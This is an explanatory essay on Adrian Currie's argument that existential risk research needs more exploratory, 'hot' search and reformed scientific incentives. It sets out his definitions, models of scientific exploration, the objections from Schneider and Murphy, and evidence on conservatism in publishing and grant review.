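# Adrian Currie's argument for a more creative science of existential risk

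## What does Currie argue, and where did the argument come from?

Existential risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or destroy crucial parts of its civilisation. The field is young and covers risks ranging from asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes to engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), the philosopher of science Adrian Currie argues that science in its present form is too cautious to study such events well. He thinks the research needs wide and sometimes speculative exploration, but scientists are mostly rewarded for staying close to what their colleagues already accept, so he concludes that the rewards should change.

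In a ten-page paper in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science Part A*, Currie argues informally, drawing on other people's models, some history of science, and his own earlier work on how scientists cope when evidence is scarce. The paper reports no new data or models.

### Currie and the Cambridge centre

That earlier work is mostly about palaeontology, geology and archaeology. Researchers in these historical sciences have to reconstruct the past from patchy remains, and they can seldom run experiments on it. According to CSER's biographical page *Adrian Currie*, he argues that such sciences often succeed because they are messy, opportunistic and "methodologically omnivorous", meaning that their practitioners will use any method or scrap of evidence that helps. He spent two years as a research associate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), then took up a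 lectureship at the University of Exeter, as he told an interviewer for *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, published by CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre. He was therefore used to thin evidence when he began studying human extinction, and he expected research habits that work in palaeontology to be of some use there too.

Much of the argument was already circulating at CSER. The philosopher Huw Price founded the centre with the astronomer Martin Rees and the technology entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees in 2012, when they were planning the centre, that some of its possible topics looked "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, since serious dangers might be going unexamined because working on them was bad for one's reputation. Three years later the centre won a grant from the Templeton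 World Charity Foundation, and one of the five subprojects was titled "Extreme risk and the culture of science". The application, which Price reprints, argues that finding extreme technological risks requires a wide search, which science does badly because it is conservative. It adds that this normally does limited harm, because good ideas are eventually accepted, but that with risks of this kind a long delay could be extremely harmful.

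Two of Currie's three main premises are in that paragraph, and the same grant paid for his research. This doesn't count against the argument, but it does mean that Currie was developing a view his centre already held, and that agreement from CSER is weak evidence for it. He also changed the view in an important way. Price is mostly concerned with mavericks, individual researchers whose colleagues shun them for taking up disreputable ideas. Currie looks at the whole community and the incentives its members work under, and treats the shunning of mavericks as one cause of caution among many.

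He presented the paper at a workshop, "Risk & the Culture of Science", held at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 28 to 30 April 2017. CSER organised it with When Experts Disagree, a Dublin-based project that studied disagreement among scientific experts. Price writes that the speakers included several researchers whom the organisers called their mavericks. These researchers felt that their work had put their reputations at risk, in fields such as nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion (the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature). CSER's page for the event, *Risk & the Culture of Science*, describes a practical hope of designing a "maverick room", a safe space for fringe researchers, and raises the question of whether anyone could engineer one. When Experts Disagree's announcement, *Risk & The Culture of Science* (2017), adds "and would this actually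 help?", a question that also applies to Currie's proposal.

Currie posted a preprint in June 2018, and the journal version went online that September. It belongs to a special issue that he edited. In his introduction, *Creativity, conservativeness & the social epistemology of science* (2018), he describes the six papers as tackling "promotion questions" about which features shape a scientific community and which of them one might change to get the kind of knowledge one wants. Several of the other papers bear directly on his case. Shahar Avin wrote on mavericks and funding lotteries, Remco Heesen on whether seeking credit gives scientists reason to be mavericks, and Cailin O'Connor on how conservative science might spread by a kind of natural selection. Readers sometimes place Currie's paper in the journal *Futures* by mistake, probably because he and his CSER colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh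 edited a special issue on catastrophic risk there at about the same time.

The paper reappeared in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection from researchers in and around CSER. The book's editors, Beard and Hobson, say that the paper's research agenda has "profoundly impacted" CSER's research culture and approach. They are well placed to know, but they are describing their own community. The grant application had much the same outlook in 2015, so it is hard to tell how much the paper shaped that culture rather than reflecting it.

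### What counts as an existential risk

Currie defines an existential risk as a threat to the existence of a particular thing. A pedestrian takes a personal existential risk by crossing the road, and the human species takes one by amassing nuclear weapons. He distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones, which are defined by their scale, which one might measure in deaths or money. To call a risk existential, one has to specify who or what might cease to exist. In practice, researchers in the field study a narrow band of such risks, those that threaten the human species or crucial aspects of its civilisation, and they concentrate on dangers from new technology.

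Currie admits that his definition is idiosyncratic. The usual one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a risk existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The definitions differ on a collapse that destroys most of modern civilisation but is followed by a full recovery a thousand years later. Currie's wording covers this case because crucial parts of a civilisation have ceased to exist, while Bostrom's excludes it because the long-run potential survived. Another difficult case is a world that carries on comfortably but can never improve again. Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe, but on Currie's wording it is hard to say what has ceased to exist.

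Currie sees no need for a single official definition so long as people are clear about which one they are using. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh use Bostrom's in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to the *Futures* issue, and stress that existential catastrophes cut off the possibility of recovery. The choice makes little difference to the argument about incentives. Currie reasons from typical cases, which he describes as more or less unprecedented, large in scale, complex and improbable, and an extinction-level accident with a new technology fits both definitions.

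### Studying science as a community

Currie worries about how groups of scientists behave, so he places his concern within social epistemology, the study of how communities come to know things. Philosophers traditionally asked what a single person should believe, given the evidence of the senses. But scientists depend on journals, databases, laboratories and the word of colleagues, and Currie calls the lone researcher at a microscope "an impoverished starting point" for understanding science.

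Currie calls one popular way of doing social epistemology the economic approach. Philosophers who use it treat scientists as agents seeking credit, meaning recognition and its benefits, and use simple equations or computer simulations to see how a community of such agents would behave. This lets them test platitudes, such as the idea that it is always good for information to flow freely. In Kevin Zollman's 2010 model, simulated scientists choose between two options without knowing which is better, and learn from their own results and those of their neighbours. If each scientist sees only some of the others' results, the group is more likely to explore both options, whereas a fully connected group may settle on the worse one after a run of bad luck. Limiting what scientists know about each other's results can therefore help the community without making any individual scientist more adventurous.

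The economic approach is a method that philosophers use, not a habit of scientists. The summary printed above the chapter in the 2024 reprint can mislead on this point, because it lists the approach among the causes of scientific conservatism, as if scientists had lately taken it up. In the paper, Currie draws on the approach for ideas in his diagnosis. He thinks a simple model can show that a bit of variety might matter, but probably cannot establish how conservative science is today or how to change it.

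To fill that gap, Currie describes a field's epistemic situation, meaning the challenges it faces in producing knowledge and the resources it has for meeting them. This situation depends on ethics and available technology as well as on what the field studies. Biologists can repeat fine-grained experiments on the development of fruit flies, while drug researchers rely on randomised trials, presumably in part because it would be wrong to do to people what biologists do to flies. For existential risk, the challenges include a lack of precedents and uncertainty about which dangers to look for. The resources include the methods of other sciences that also work with very little evidence.

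### The argument in steps

Currie does not number his premises, but the reasoning comes down to this:

1. The incentives of present-day science favour cold search, which is methodical search close to what researchers already expect.
2. The study of existential risk needs hot search, which leaps to distant possibilities and gives less weight to prior expectations.
3. A field's incentives should fit its epistemic situation, so that they promote the results people want from it.
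4. Therefore the incentives governing research on existential risk should change so as to encourage hot search.

Currie's claim that science favours cold search is a factual claim about institutions. He bases it on features such as peer-reviewed funding and the scarcity of permanent jobs, and takes much of the history from the philosopher Kyle Stanford. His claim that existential risk needs hot search is about method, and he supports it with the features of the risks themselves and the example of the historical sciences. Together, the two claims imply only a mismatch between what the incentives encourage and what the field needs. Currie needs the third premise to make that mismatch a reason to act.

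The argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that research on existential risk is worth having. Currie defends this briefly, arguing that if human extinction is bad, then even a little knowledge that might make it less likely is worth having. The second, which gets less attention, is that people in the field work under roughly the same incentives as other scientists. The argument needs this assumption because his evidence of conservatism concerns science in general, while his conclusion concerns one small field. Currie grants that his account of science is very general and that there will be local exceptions, "some rather glaring". CSER itself might be one, since it won its grant by promising to cast the net widely, although a researcher on a two-year post there still has to find another job afterwards.

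Currie's conclusion is modest. He writes that "nothing negative follows directly" from conservatism in science, and for all he has shown, cold search might be the best strategy in most cases. He picked existential risk as a relatively clear example of a subject that needs something else, not as the only one. He compares it with palaeontology and with conservation biology, where people also have to give advice before the evidence is in.

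Currie offers a list of possible sources of conservatism, which he calls speculative and surely incomplete, but no policy programme. He says that working out which incentives to change, and how, is "above my paygrade", at least in this paper. He suggests going further by using simple models to propose changes, checking the proposals against detailed descriptions of the field and any available data, and then running trials. He mentions a few experiments already under way, such as grants from the US National Science Foundation for exploratory research and the journal *PLOS ONE*'s policy of publishing any result that its reviewers judge methodologically sound. He also points out that such trials put individual scientists' livelihoods at risk, and he wants safety nets for participants.

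### Well-adapted science

The premise about fit uses Currie's own term, "well adapted". A scientific community is well adapted to the extent that its incentives promote the research outcomes people want, given the epistemic situation. This definition doesn't itself favour creativity. In a field with good data and a well-understood problem, well-adapted incentives might reward patient, conservative work and very little else. The premise is hard to reject, since few people would defend incentives that work against the results they want. There is more room to disagree about the two factual premises and about whether a change would do more good than harm.

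Currie distinguishes his notion of adaptation from two others. One is scientists' own adaptation to the incentives they face. If reviewers like safe proposals, sensible researchers write them, and a community of such researchers is well adapted to its funding system, but the system may still be poorly adapted to the problem. Currie thinks much work in the economic approach concentrates on how scientists respond to a given set of incentives and leaves this distinction implicit. He is interested in the incentives themselves and sees no need to help scientists adapt to them, since "they'll do that well enough without our help".

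The other related idea is Philip Kitcher's well-ordered science. Kitcher, also a philosopher of science, asks how a society should decide which research to pursue. Roughly, a science is well ordered to the extent that its agenda matches the one a deliberation would produce after weighing three things: what people would want from research if they were properly informed, how efficiently each programme would deliver it, and what money, resources and ethical compromises each would require. The theory is mainly about choosing the right questions and pursuing them within acceptable practical and ethical limits.

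Currie argues that a science could pass this test and still be badly adapted. Suppose that, after a proper debate, a public body makes a good decision to fund research on engineered pandemics. The researchers may still need to publish in the leading journals of their home disciplines to keep their jobs. They will then drift towards the parts of the problem that those journals tend to publish, and neglect the awkward questions that fall between disciplines. The deliberators chose a good topic, but they treated the programme's efficiency as fixed, when it depended partly on how the researchers' careers worked, which people can partly control.

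Currie's view differs from Kitcher's, though perhaps less sharply than Currie suggests. Kitcher's ideal panel could ask how efficient a research programme would be under different career rules, then choose the rules along with the topic. Kitcher had also written in 1990 that philosophers had ignored the social structure of science and that the point was to change it. Currie mostly shifts attention to the career rules. A funder who has made existential risk a priority still has to decide how to hire, judge and promote the people who will study it, and on Currie's account that decision may matter as much as the choice of topic.

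## What does Currie mean by creativity, and does his definition work?

Currie defines creativity by where researchers look, whether or not they find anything valuable there. Most philosophers who write about creativity say a creative thing must be both new and valuable, and many add that someone must have produced it on purpose, but Currie sets most of this aside. He wants a definition that applies to communities as well as individuals and that connects with the models of the economic approach. Among existing accounts, he feels closest to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's "exploratory creativity", the search for new ideas within a space of possible ones.

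### Hot and cold search

Currie's definition starts from developmental psychology. In 2017 Alison Gopnik and colleagues suggested that humans have a long childhood because children and adults are good at different things. Children explore, which teaches them what kind of world they have been born into, and adults exploit what they have learned by acting on it efficiently. The distinction between exploring and exploiting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards and must divide its time between trying new actions and repeating those that have brought the highest rewards. Currie reports that in the experiments, younger children usually solved problems less efficiently than adults but did better when the solution depended on an unusual pattern of reasoning. Presumably the adults had learned from experience not to expect such patterns.

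Currie uses temperature as a metaphor for different ways of searching for answers. Hot molecules move erratically and cold ones move slowly. Similarly, a cold searcher works methodically through nearby answers, while a hot searcher jumps around the solution space, the set of possible answers or approaches to a problem.

Currie uses a person's priors, meaning how likely they think each answer is before testing it, to say which answers are close at hand. Suppose someone has to guess the number that follows 1, 3, 5, 7. Currie's immediate guess is 9, because he expects the odd numbers to continue, but nothing in the sequence forces this. He takes some alternatives from the philosopher John Norton. The next number could be 11, if the sequence is 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2, if it is the first decimal digits of 359/2645. Guessing 9 is a cold search. A hot searcher gives less weight to expectations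 and may try an answer that looks unlikely, or even one that has failed before.

An individual's creativity, then, is proportional to how likely they are to attempt a distant solution, with distance measured from their own priors. So the same idea can be distant for one researcher and close for another. A shipping insurance specialist might think it obvious that a volcanic eruption could do much of its damage by closing a trade route, while a volcanologist might never consider it.

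The definition fits a daring adult better than it fits Gopnik's children. A person can search hot by having firm expectations and ignoring them, or by having few expectations, and children probably do the second more often. But if a child thinks 2 and 9 are equally likely, 2 isn't distant by the child's own priors, so under the definition guessing 2 is no more creative than guessing 9. One could fix this by measuring distance from what informed people generally expect, but then how creative someone is would depend on what other people believe.

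### Creative people and creative communities

Currie defines a community's creativity separately from an individual's, as proportional to the likelihood that the community's members will explore a wide solution space. He doesn't treat it as the sum of the members' creativity. Cautious researchers can explore a wide space together if they start from very different places in it. Bold researchers may add little to what the group knows if the results of earlier searches get lost.

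An invented example shows how much the two definitions can differ. A problem has ten possible approaches, two of which no one has thought of, and five researchers make one attempt each.

- If they are cold searchers who share a favourite approach, they all try it, and the group covers 1 approach.
- If they are cold searchers with five different favourites, perhaps because they trained in different fields, the group covers 5.
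- If they are hot searchers who each choose evenly among the eight conceived approaches, without consulting one another, the group covers about 3.9 on average.

The last figure comes from the chance that all five researchers miss a given approach, which is (7/8)⁵, or about 0.51. The expected number of approaches covered is therefore 8 × (1 − 0.51), or about 3.9. The hot searchers cover as many approaches as the five varied specialists only when each searcher picks a different one, which happens about one time in five. So the individuals who are most creative by Currie's first definition form a less creative community, by his second, than five specialists who each stick to a different approach.

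Currie often writes as if existential risk research needed hot search, but the things he wants from the field, such as many disciplines and a variety of methods, are features of a community. A field could have them even if each of its members worked quite conservatively.

Currie also distinguishes creativity from thoroughness, since both hot and cold searches can eventually cover everything. In the invented example, a single cold searcher working methodically down the list of conceived approaches would finish in eight attempts, while a hot search, choosing at random, would take about 22 on average. The advantage of hot search comes early. After five attempts, there is a 49% chance that someone has tried the approach at the bottom of the list, which the methodical searcher hasn't reached.

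### How the models represent search

Currie relates his definition to two families of models. Zollman's simulation belongs to the first, bandit models, which are named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Each of the two options is a lever with a fixed chance of a fixed payoff. In Currie's terms, the more creative scientists take longer to settle on a favourite. They pull the worse lever more often, but they are less likely to get stuck with it. By his definition for groups, Zollman's limits on sharing results make the community more creative. But the model has only two levers, so there isn't much space to explore.

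Epistemic landscape models leave more room for creativity. In Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's 2009 version, each square of a grid represents one way of approaching a topic, such as the experimental set-up that Gopnik's laboratory uses to study children. Its height represents the significance of what researchers would find there. Simulated researchers start at random squares and look for the peaks. Followers prefer squares that others have already explored, and mavericks prefer unexplored ones. A population with too many followers can end up on a minor peak and miss a higher one, though being a maverick is likely to require more resources.

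In most of these models, researchers can move only to neighbouring squares. Mavericks therefore cannot leap, so they are not hot searchers in Currie's sense, but a population that includes them still tends to explore more of the grid. Currie also cites Weisberg and Muldoon's remark that we may care about how much ground a community covers as well as whether it finds the peaks. He thinks coverage can matter more in some fields, particularly those with many peaks. Staying put may also be as much of a gamble as leaping if researchers know nothing about the terrain, because they are as likely to be near bad solutions as good ones.

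Both families of models are limited because the modeller sets the options before the simulation begins, and the simulated scientists never add new ones, such as a third lever or an extra row on the grid.

### The dinosaur family tree

Currie's main example from real science is a case where the options did change. For over a century, palaeontologists divided the dinosaurs into the bird-hipped Ornithischia and the lizard-hipped Saurischia. They assigned early fossils to one group or the other by features of the hips, and the division shaped their questions about how dinosaurs evolved and spread. In 2017 Matthew Baron and colleagues reanalysed a wide range of anatomical characters and produced a tree with a very different basic division. Max Langer and colleagues replied with an analysis that recovered the traditional tree. Baron's team answered that the support for the traditional tree was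 very weak and that the result was statistically indistinguishable from their own.

Currie does not say who is right. The important change for him is that the base of the tree is open to dispute again, so researchers can pursue hypotheses the old scheme had ruled out. He describes this as a shift from a colder science to a warmer one.

The case is a good example of how shared expectations can narrow a field. It is a less convincing example of hot search because, by Currie's account, the change came from a broad reanalysis of anatomical evidence, which sounds fairly methodical, and the result altered what everyone else thought worth trying. Currie and Turner explain in *Creativity Without Agency* (2023) that Boden calls creativity exploratory when people search a space of ideas and transformational when they change the space itself. Currie's best example looks more like transformational creativity,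 although he built his 2019 definition for the exploratory kind.

### Telling creative search from chaotic search

Five researchers who chose their approaches at random would score well on Currie's definition. He concedes that his account is "not obviously sensitive" to the difference between a creative search and a chaotic one, and suggests that looking at how people update their priors might help distinguish them. Someone who revises their expectations after a strange idea fails is at least learning, which a purely chaotic searcher may not be. The definition also leaves out what Currie calls ingenuity, the trained sense some people have for which odd trick might work in an outlandish situation, and it has no place for creativity within a cold search.

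One could also exclude chaos by putting value back into the definition. In *Novel & worthy*, Sánchez-Dorado argues that "creative" both describes and praises, much as "dogmatic" both describes and criticises. The value need not be truth or practical success. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines mostly came to nothing, but she thinks his sketches had value because they extended the study of flight and air resistance. In science, she thinks the worth of creative models and methods lies in clarifying a tradition, being fruitful or serving exploratory aims. If she is right about ordinary usage, calling for "more creative" science sounds like praise for wider search before anyone has shown that it would do any good.

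But Currie has a reason to leave value out. If creative work were valuable by definition, hardly anyone could deny that existential risk research, or any other field, needs more of it. His definition allows that creativity may be useless or harmful in some fields, so his claim that existential risk research needs it could turn out to be false.

A different remedy is the philosopher Berys Gaut's notion of flair. Someone who acts with flair has a purpose, understands the materials, judges when a rule applies, and can tell while working whether to continue, change course or stop. Someone who knocks over a tin of paint and happens to leave a beautiful pattern has not shown flair. Currie and Turner illustrate flair with Georges de Mestral, the Swiss engineer who spent about eight years developing Velcro and switched from cotton to nylon because the cotton wore out.

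Requiring flair would rule out the hat, but Gaut's notion of flair describes a single agent. De Mestral had one purpose and could judge his own progress, whereas a research community contains people with different purposes, many of whom have never read each other's work. Flair is therefore harder to apply to communities, and Currie needs his definition for communities more than his definition for individuals.

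### Ideas that nobody has had

The philosopher of science Mike Schneider raises a further objection. In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020), he argues that remarks the physicist Carlo Rovelli made in 2018 cast doubt on how far Currie's account applies. Rovelli complained that theoretical physicists had come to treat new theories as guesses, worth pursuing simply because nothing had yet ruled them out. He thought the great advances in physics had come from taking established theories and evidence very seriously. On Currie's account, the physicists Rovelli criticized look creative, since they readily try distant ideas. If Rovelli is right, their boldness has not helped their field.

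This could happen, for example, if nobody has yet conceived the idea a field needs. In that case, more hot search among existing ideas will not find it, and researchers can rarely tell whether they are in that position. In the invented example, none of the three groups ever reaches the last two approaches, even with a hundred attempts each.

Currie seems to have expected hot search to help with this problem. Following Stanford, he notes that a science that encourages cold search is unlikely to discover alternative theories. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that a hotter science would discover them. His way of measuring distance makes this gap in the argument worse, because people have priors only about ideas they have thought of. An unconceived idea is therefore neither near nor far, and the definition doesn't explain how anyone might reach it. Trying a strange approach may lead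 someone to a new idea by accident, but Currie would need to explain when and why that happens.

Hot search is still useful despite this problem. Suppose, in the invented example, that exactly one approach is right and that each of the eight conceived ones is equally likely to be it. Five hot searchers then have a 49% chance of trying it, compared with 12.5% for the five who share a favourite. Now suppose there is an even chance that the right approach is one of the two nobody has conceived. Both figures halve, to about 24% and 6%. Hot search still does better, although the assumption of equal likelihood overstates its advantage, since researchers usually have some reason for their favourites.

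The problem looks more serious because sampling existing ideas takes time away from producing new ones. If Rovelli is right about physics, producing new ideas there consists largely of paying close attention to established theories, which looks a lot like cold search. The dinosaur case may be similar. A community that rewarded only bold leaps could therefore try more of the existing ideas while producing fewer new ones.

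Schneider concludes that we do not yet understand well how creativity, conservatism and the health of inquiry are related. That seems fair, since Currie has defined one kind of breadth, which may or may not be what a struggling field lacks.

### Dividing the creative work

If careful work sometimes produces new ideas, it seems wrong to credit a community's creativity only to its boldest members. The philosopher Alice Murphy makes a similar argument in *Imagination and Creativity in the Scientific Realm*, using a model by Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes that divides the creative process into five stages: preparation, generation, insight, evaluation and externalization. People acquire expertise in the first stage, produce new ideas in the second, and have the "eureka" feeling in the third. They assess the idea in the fourth and presumably put it into a form that others can use in the fifth.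 Murphy argues that boldness belongs mainly to generation and perhaps to insight. Other people, including those Currie would count as conservative, can do the preparing and evaluating. Often no single person goes through every stage, so the creativity belongs to the group.

Murphy slightly oversimplifies by treating Currie's creative explorers as mavericks, as Currie warns that his concept isn't quite equivalent to the mavericks in the models. But Murphy's proposal makes an important improvement on Currie's definition, because a community in which some people generate wild ideas and others test them properly is not chaotic, even if some of its members are. The proposal may also offer a way to extend flair to communities, since the understanding and judgement that Gaut expects of one person could be spread over several. A funder who accepted this would have to consider how well a field sorts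 its strange ideas as well as how many it produces.

Murphy's account is less helpful with the problem of unconceived ideas. Such ideas would have to appear at the generation stage, but the account doesn't explain how they do. At most, its emphasis on preparation suggests that expertise plays some part, which would fit Rovelli's view of physics.

Currie does not appear to have published a reply to Schneider. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists several of his own works among those citing his 2019 paper, but none is devoted to answering the objection. The most relevant is his 2023 paper with the philosopher Derek Turner, which is about evolution and does not discuss Schneider. Currie and Turner argue that a process can have flair without anyone directing it. Evolution has no goals and understands nothing, but selection makes it sensitive to the environment. It also produces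 surprising things that lead people to ask how they came about, such as the extravagant horns and frills of the ceratopsid dinosaurs. They accept that nobody should praise evolution for this, but think that little else is lost by calling it creative.

If Currie and Turner are right, a research community could have flair without having a single mind. It might be enough for its members to respond to evidence, keeping the approaches that work and dropping those that don't. This would distinguish a creative community from one that picks its ideas at random. Currie and Turner also count changing the space of possibilities as a creative process, which the 2019 definition does not. But evolution gets its new variants from sources such as mutation and the recombination of genes. Extending the account to scientists would still require explaining where a community's new ideas come from, and whether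 a funder can do anything to produce more of them.

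## Is science as conservative as Currie says, and would changing its incentives help?

Currie builds his case on Kyle Stanford's 2015 historical argument, which compared present-day science with science before the nineteenth century. Stanford concluded that scientists now have less freedom and less reason to challenge established theories, and he blamed three changes.

Science became a profession in the mid-nineteenth century. This opened it to people from lower social classes, but it also made scientists depend on their peers' approval, so anyone who wanted a career had to accept much of what those peers believed. After the Second World War, governments began to pay for research through competitions in which other scientists judged the proposals. Currie adds that these funders were few, tended to favour large projects, and usually wanted applicants to set out their goals in advance, which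 is hard to do for exploratory work. The last change was the growth of big science, with its standard procedures and large, hierarchical laboratories. Researchers there may be well into their careers before they can choose a direction. By then, a laboratory head who pursues an unorthodox project and loses the grant puts the jobs of a "small army" of junior staff at risk.

### Currie's list

Currie adds several pressures of his own and puts ten sources of conservatism in a table, which comes down to this:

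| Source | Why it makes science more cautious |
|---|---|
| Peer review | Success depends on pleasing peers, and funding and publication slow down |
| Centralised funding | Funders tend towards large, safe projects |
| Explicit success criteria | Exploratory research is hard to sell |
| Uniform publishing standards | Only some results appear, so researchers choose questions likely to produce them |
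| Crowded job market | Researchers look for the safest bets |
| Focus on disciplines | Interdisciplinary work can damage a career, especially early on |
| Institutionalised teaching | Students absorb a tacit consensus |
| Informal gatekeeping | Gossip and suspicion create "reputation traps" |
| Public attention | Poor communication can cause overreaction or a loss of faith |
| Differences between laboratories | Cautious strategies may pass more easily to new laboratories |

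The job market is perhaps the most plausible of these. Currie cites a *Nature* editorial on a survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists, three quarters of whom intended to pursue careers in science. The editorial estimated that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post. With those odds, few people will hurt their chances further by pursuing a strange idea.

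Still, the list gives reasons to expect caution but doesn't measure it. Currie admits that it is speculative, and he doesn't estimate how strong any of the pressures are. He also says little about pressures in the other direction, though he wonders in a footnote whether awards like the Nobel Prizes encourage riskier work. Public attention also seems out of place on the list, since he presents it as a difficulty of studying existential risk rather than as a feature of science in general.

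### Reputation traps

Price's term "reputation trap" describes a field so disreputable that scientists endanger their own standing just by considering it with an open mind. His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported signs of it, other laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and most physicists came to regard the subject as pseudoscience. Price points out that a failure to replicate can only be provisional, so careful later experiments ought to be of interest. But scientists outside the field won't look at them for fear of damaging their reputations, and those inside it can't persuade them to because they have already lost their credibility. Price thinks the same fear keeps scientists from asking whether the barriers to considering such fields are too high.

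Cold fusion shows how a reputation trap works, but it's weak evidence that traps do much harm, because the mainstream may be right about it. Price has a better example in Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed at first for their discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Patients would presumably have had better treatment sooner if colleagues had listened. But history contains far more fringe ideas that came to nothing, as is conceded in the grant application that Price reprints. To know whether reputation traps are bad overall, one would have to count the wasted effort they prevent as well as the discoveries they delay.

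### How laboratories reproduce

Currie's last entry, on differences between laboratories, comes from a simulation in O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019). It starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking. Cautious laboratories succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking ones succeed much less often, and many never succeed at all, but each success earns between 2 and 20 units, depending on the run. In every round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. The laboratory with the most credit in a second random sample then founds a new one of its own kind, so larger samples make competition fiercer.

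The cautious laboratories don't always win when caution brings greater rewards on average. With a reward of 10 units, a risk-taking laboratory could initially expect about 0.5 units per round, against 0.8 for a cautious one, yet each type took over equally often. Only the most successful laboratories reproduce, and because risky work has such variable results, these are often risk-takers that got lucky or had an unusually good project. Stronger competition helped the risk-takers even more, which counts against Stanford's suggestion that competition for posts makes science cautious.

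The result also depends on whether students can inherit their supervisor's success. Someone who documents salamanders can train students to do the same, but a student of Einstein probably can't repeat his success. O'Connor found that, at a reward of 7 units, cautious laboratories tended to take over when the students of risk-takers seldom inherited their supervisor's success rate.

Currie includes cautious strategies in his list because he thinks they are probably easier to pass on. But he also says O'Connor's model should make people hesitate before assuming that competition selects for conservatism. This is compatible with his entry on the crowded job market, despite the apparent tension, because competition could frighten individual scientists into safe projects while also favouring the few laboratories whose risky projects succeeded. O'Connor's model covers only the second effect, and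 it leaves out young researchers' need to publish quickly before they apply for jobs. Competition could therefore make science either more or less conservative overall.

### Why credit is a blunt tool

Heesen argues in *The credit incentive to be a maverick* that making science bolder by changing what earns credit is harder than it sounds. In his model, a scientist planning a project chooses a probability of success, *p*, and a level of impact, *c*. Together these determine the speed, *λ*, at which the scientist can complete such projects. If credit is proportional to impact, the expected credit per unit of time is *p* × *c* × *λ*. Heesen assumes that aiming for more impact or more certainty reduces speed, that the loss grows as one aims higher, and that no project is certain to succeed. He then proves that each scientist has exactly one best choice. That choice may be bold or safe, depending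 on how much speed the scientist has to give up for impact or certainty. Heesen takes this trade-off to reflect the scientist's own abilities and to be fairly stable over a career. There's no reason to expect these abilities to produce a good mix of mavericks and followers.

The funder could reward high impact more heavily, for instance by making credit proportional to the square of impact. In Heesen's example, the more cautious of two scientists then aims for an impact of 0.53 instead of 0.38, and the bolder one for 0.64 instead of 0.52. Both become bolder, but two scientists with the same abilities would still make the same choice. If a field has 30% bold and 70% cautious researchers and needs 60% and 40%, Heesen argues, such rewards can't produce that mix. They may also worsen the distribution of scientists across problems, since the philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that credit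 in proportion to impact leads scientists to spread out sensibly.

This matters more because Currie wants scientists to explore widely as a community, not only to be more daring. They do that by pursuing different ideas, and higher rewards for impact might lead them all to pursue the same ones.

Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), suggest that scientists may have good reasons to keep rewards that favor caution. Other scientists can see what a researcher publishes, but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. When a project yields nothing, they can't tell bad luck from laziness. So they have to reward publication to keep people working, and this discourages projects that might leave nothing to publish. They could compensate by offering very large rewards for major discoveries, but then many hard-working scientists would have little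 to live on.

In one worked example, a scientist's expected output is *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*), where *e* is effort and *r* is risk, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Output peaks at 0.25, when effort is 1 and risk is 0.5. A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could get researchers to that point by making rewards steeply unequal. Researchers who set the rewards themselves would choose more equal ones, which would leave them better off but reduce output to about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the peak.

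Gross and Bergstrom prove that rewards discourage risk in this way when effort affects only the chance of publishing. For a more realistic case, they give only a numerical example. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project, whereas real researchers can combine a risky project with safer ones. But if they're broadly right, part of the caution that Currie wants to reduce is a side effect of protecting scientists' livelihoods, and reformers can't simply treat it as a flaw in how science is organized.

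### What scientists publish and what reviewers like

The models show how science could become cautious. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans examined whether it has. They built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million abstracts, mostly in biomedicine and chemistry, and counted two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, about 86% of the links in published work repeated earlier ones. Another 12% joined known chemicals for the first time, and only 2% involved a chemical new to the network.

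These shares hardly changed over the period, even though the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were increasingly concentrating on established knowledge. That follows only if scientists ought to explore more as the possibilities multiply. Most possible pairs of chemicals may not be worth studying, and the steady shares could also mean that researchers were about as adventurous in 2008 as in 1983.

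Their figures on rewards support Currie's argument more. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. So for someone who wants citations, looking for a new link is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 76% as often as repeating an old one (8.38 ÷ 11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower, but they couldn't check because projects that fail to produce an article don't appear in the data. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes published new links and new chemicals more often than other scientists. The hope of exceptional recognition may therefore explain why scientists take risks at all, which would partly answer Currie's question about the Nobel Prizes.

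Evidence about grant reviewers is more direct. In a 2016 study that Avin describes in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues compared the scores of research proposals with the share of their key terms that were new to the literature. Scores were highest when about half the terms were new and dropped sharply once the share passed 70%. Reviewers' apparent dislike of very novel proposals fits Currie's argument quite well, as he is concerned with distant ideas. However, such proposals may also be worse on average, and the scores alone don't show whether reviewers were prejudiced or judged them well. The study is also ten years old, so it doesn't show whether newer schemes for high-risk research have changed reviewers' habits.

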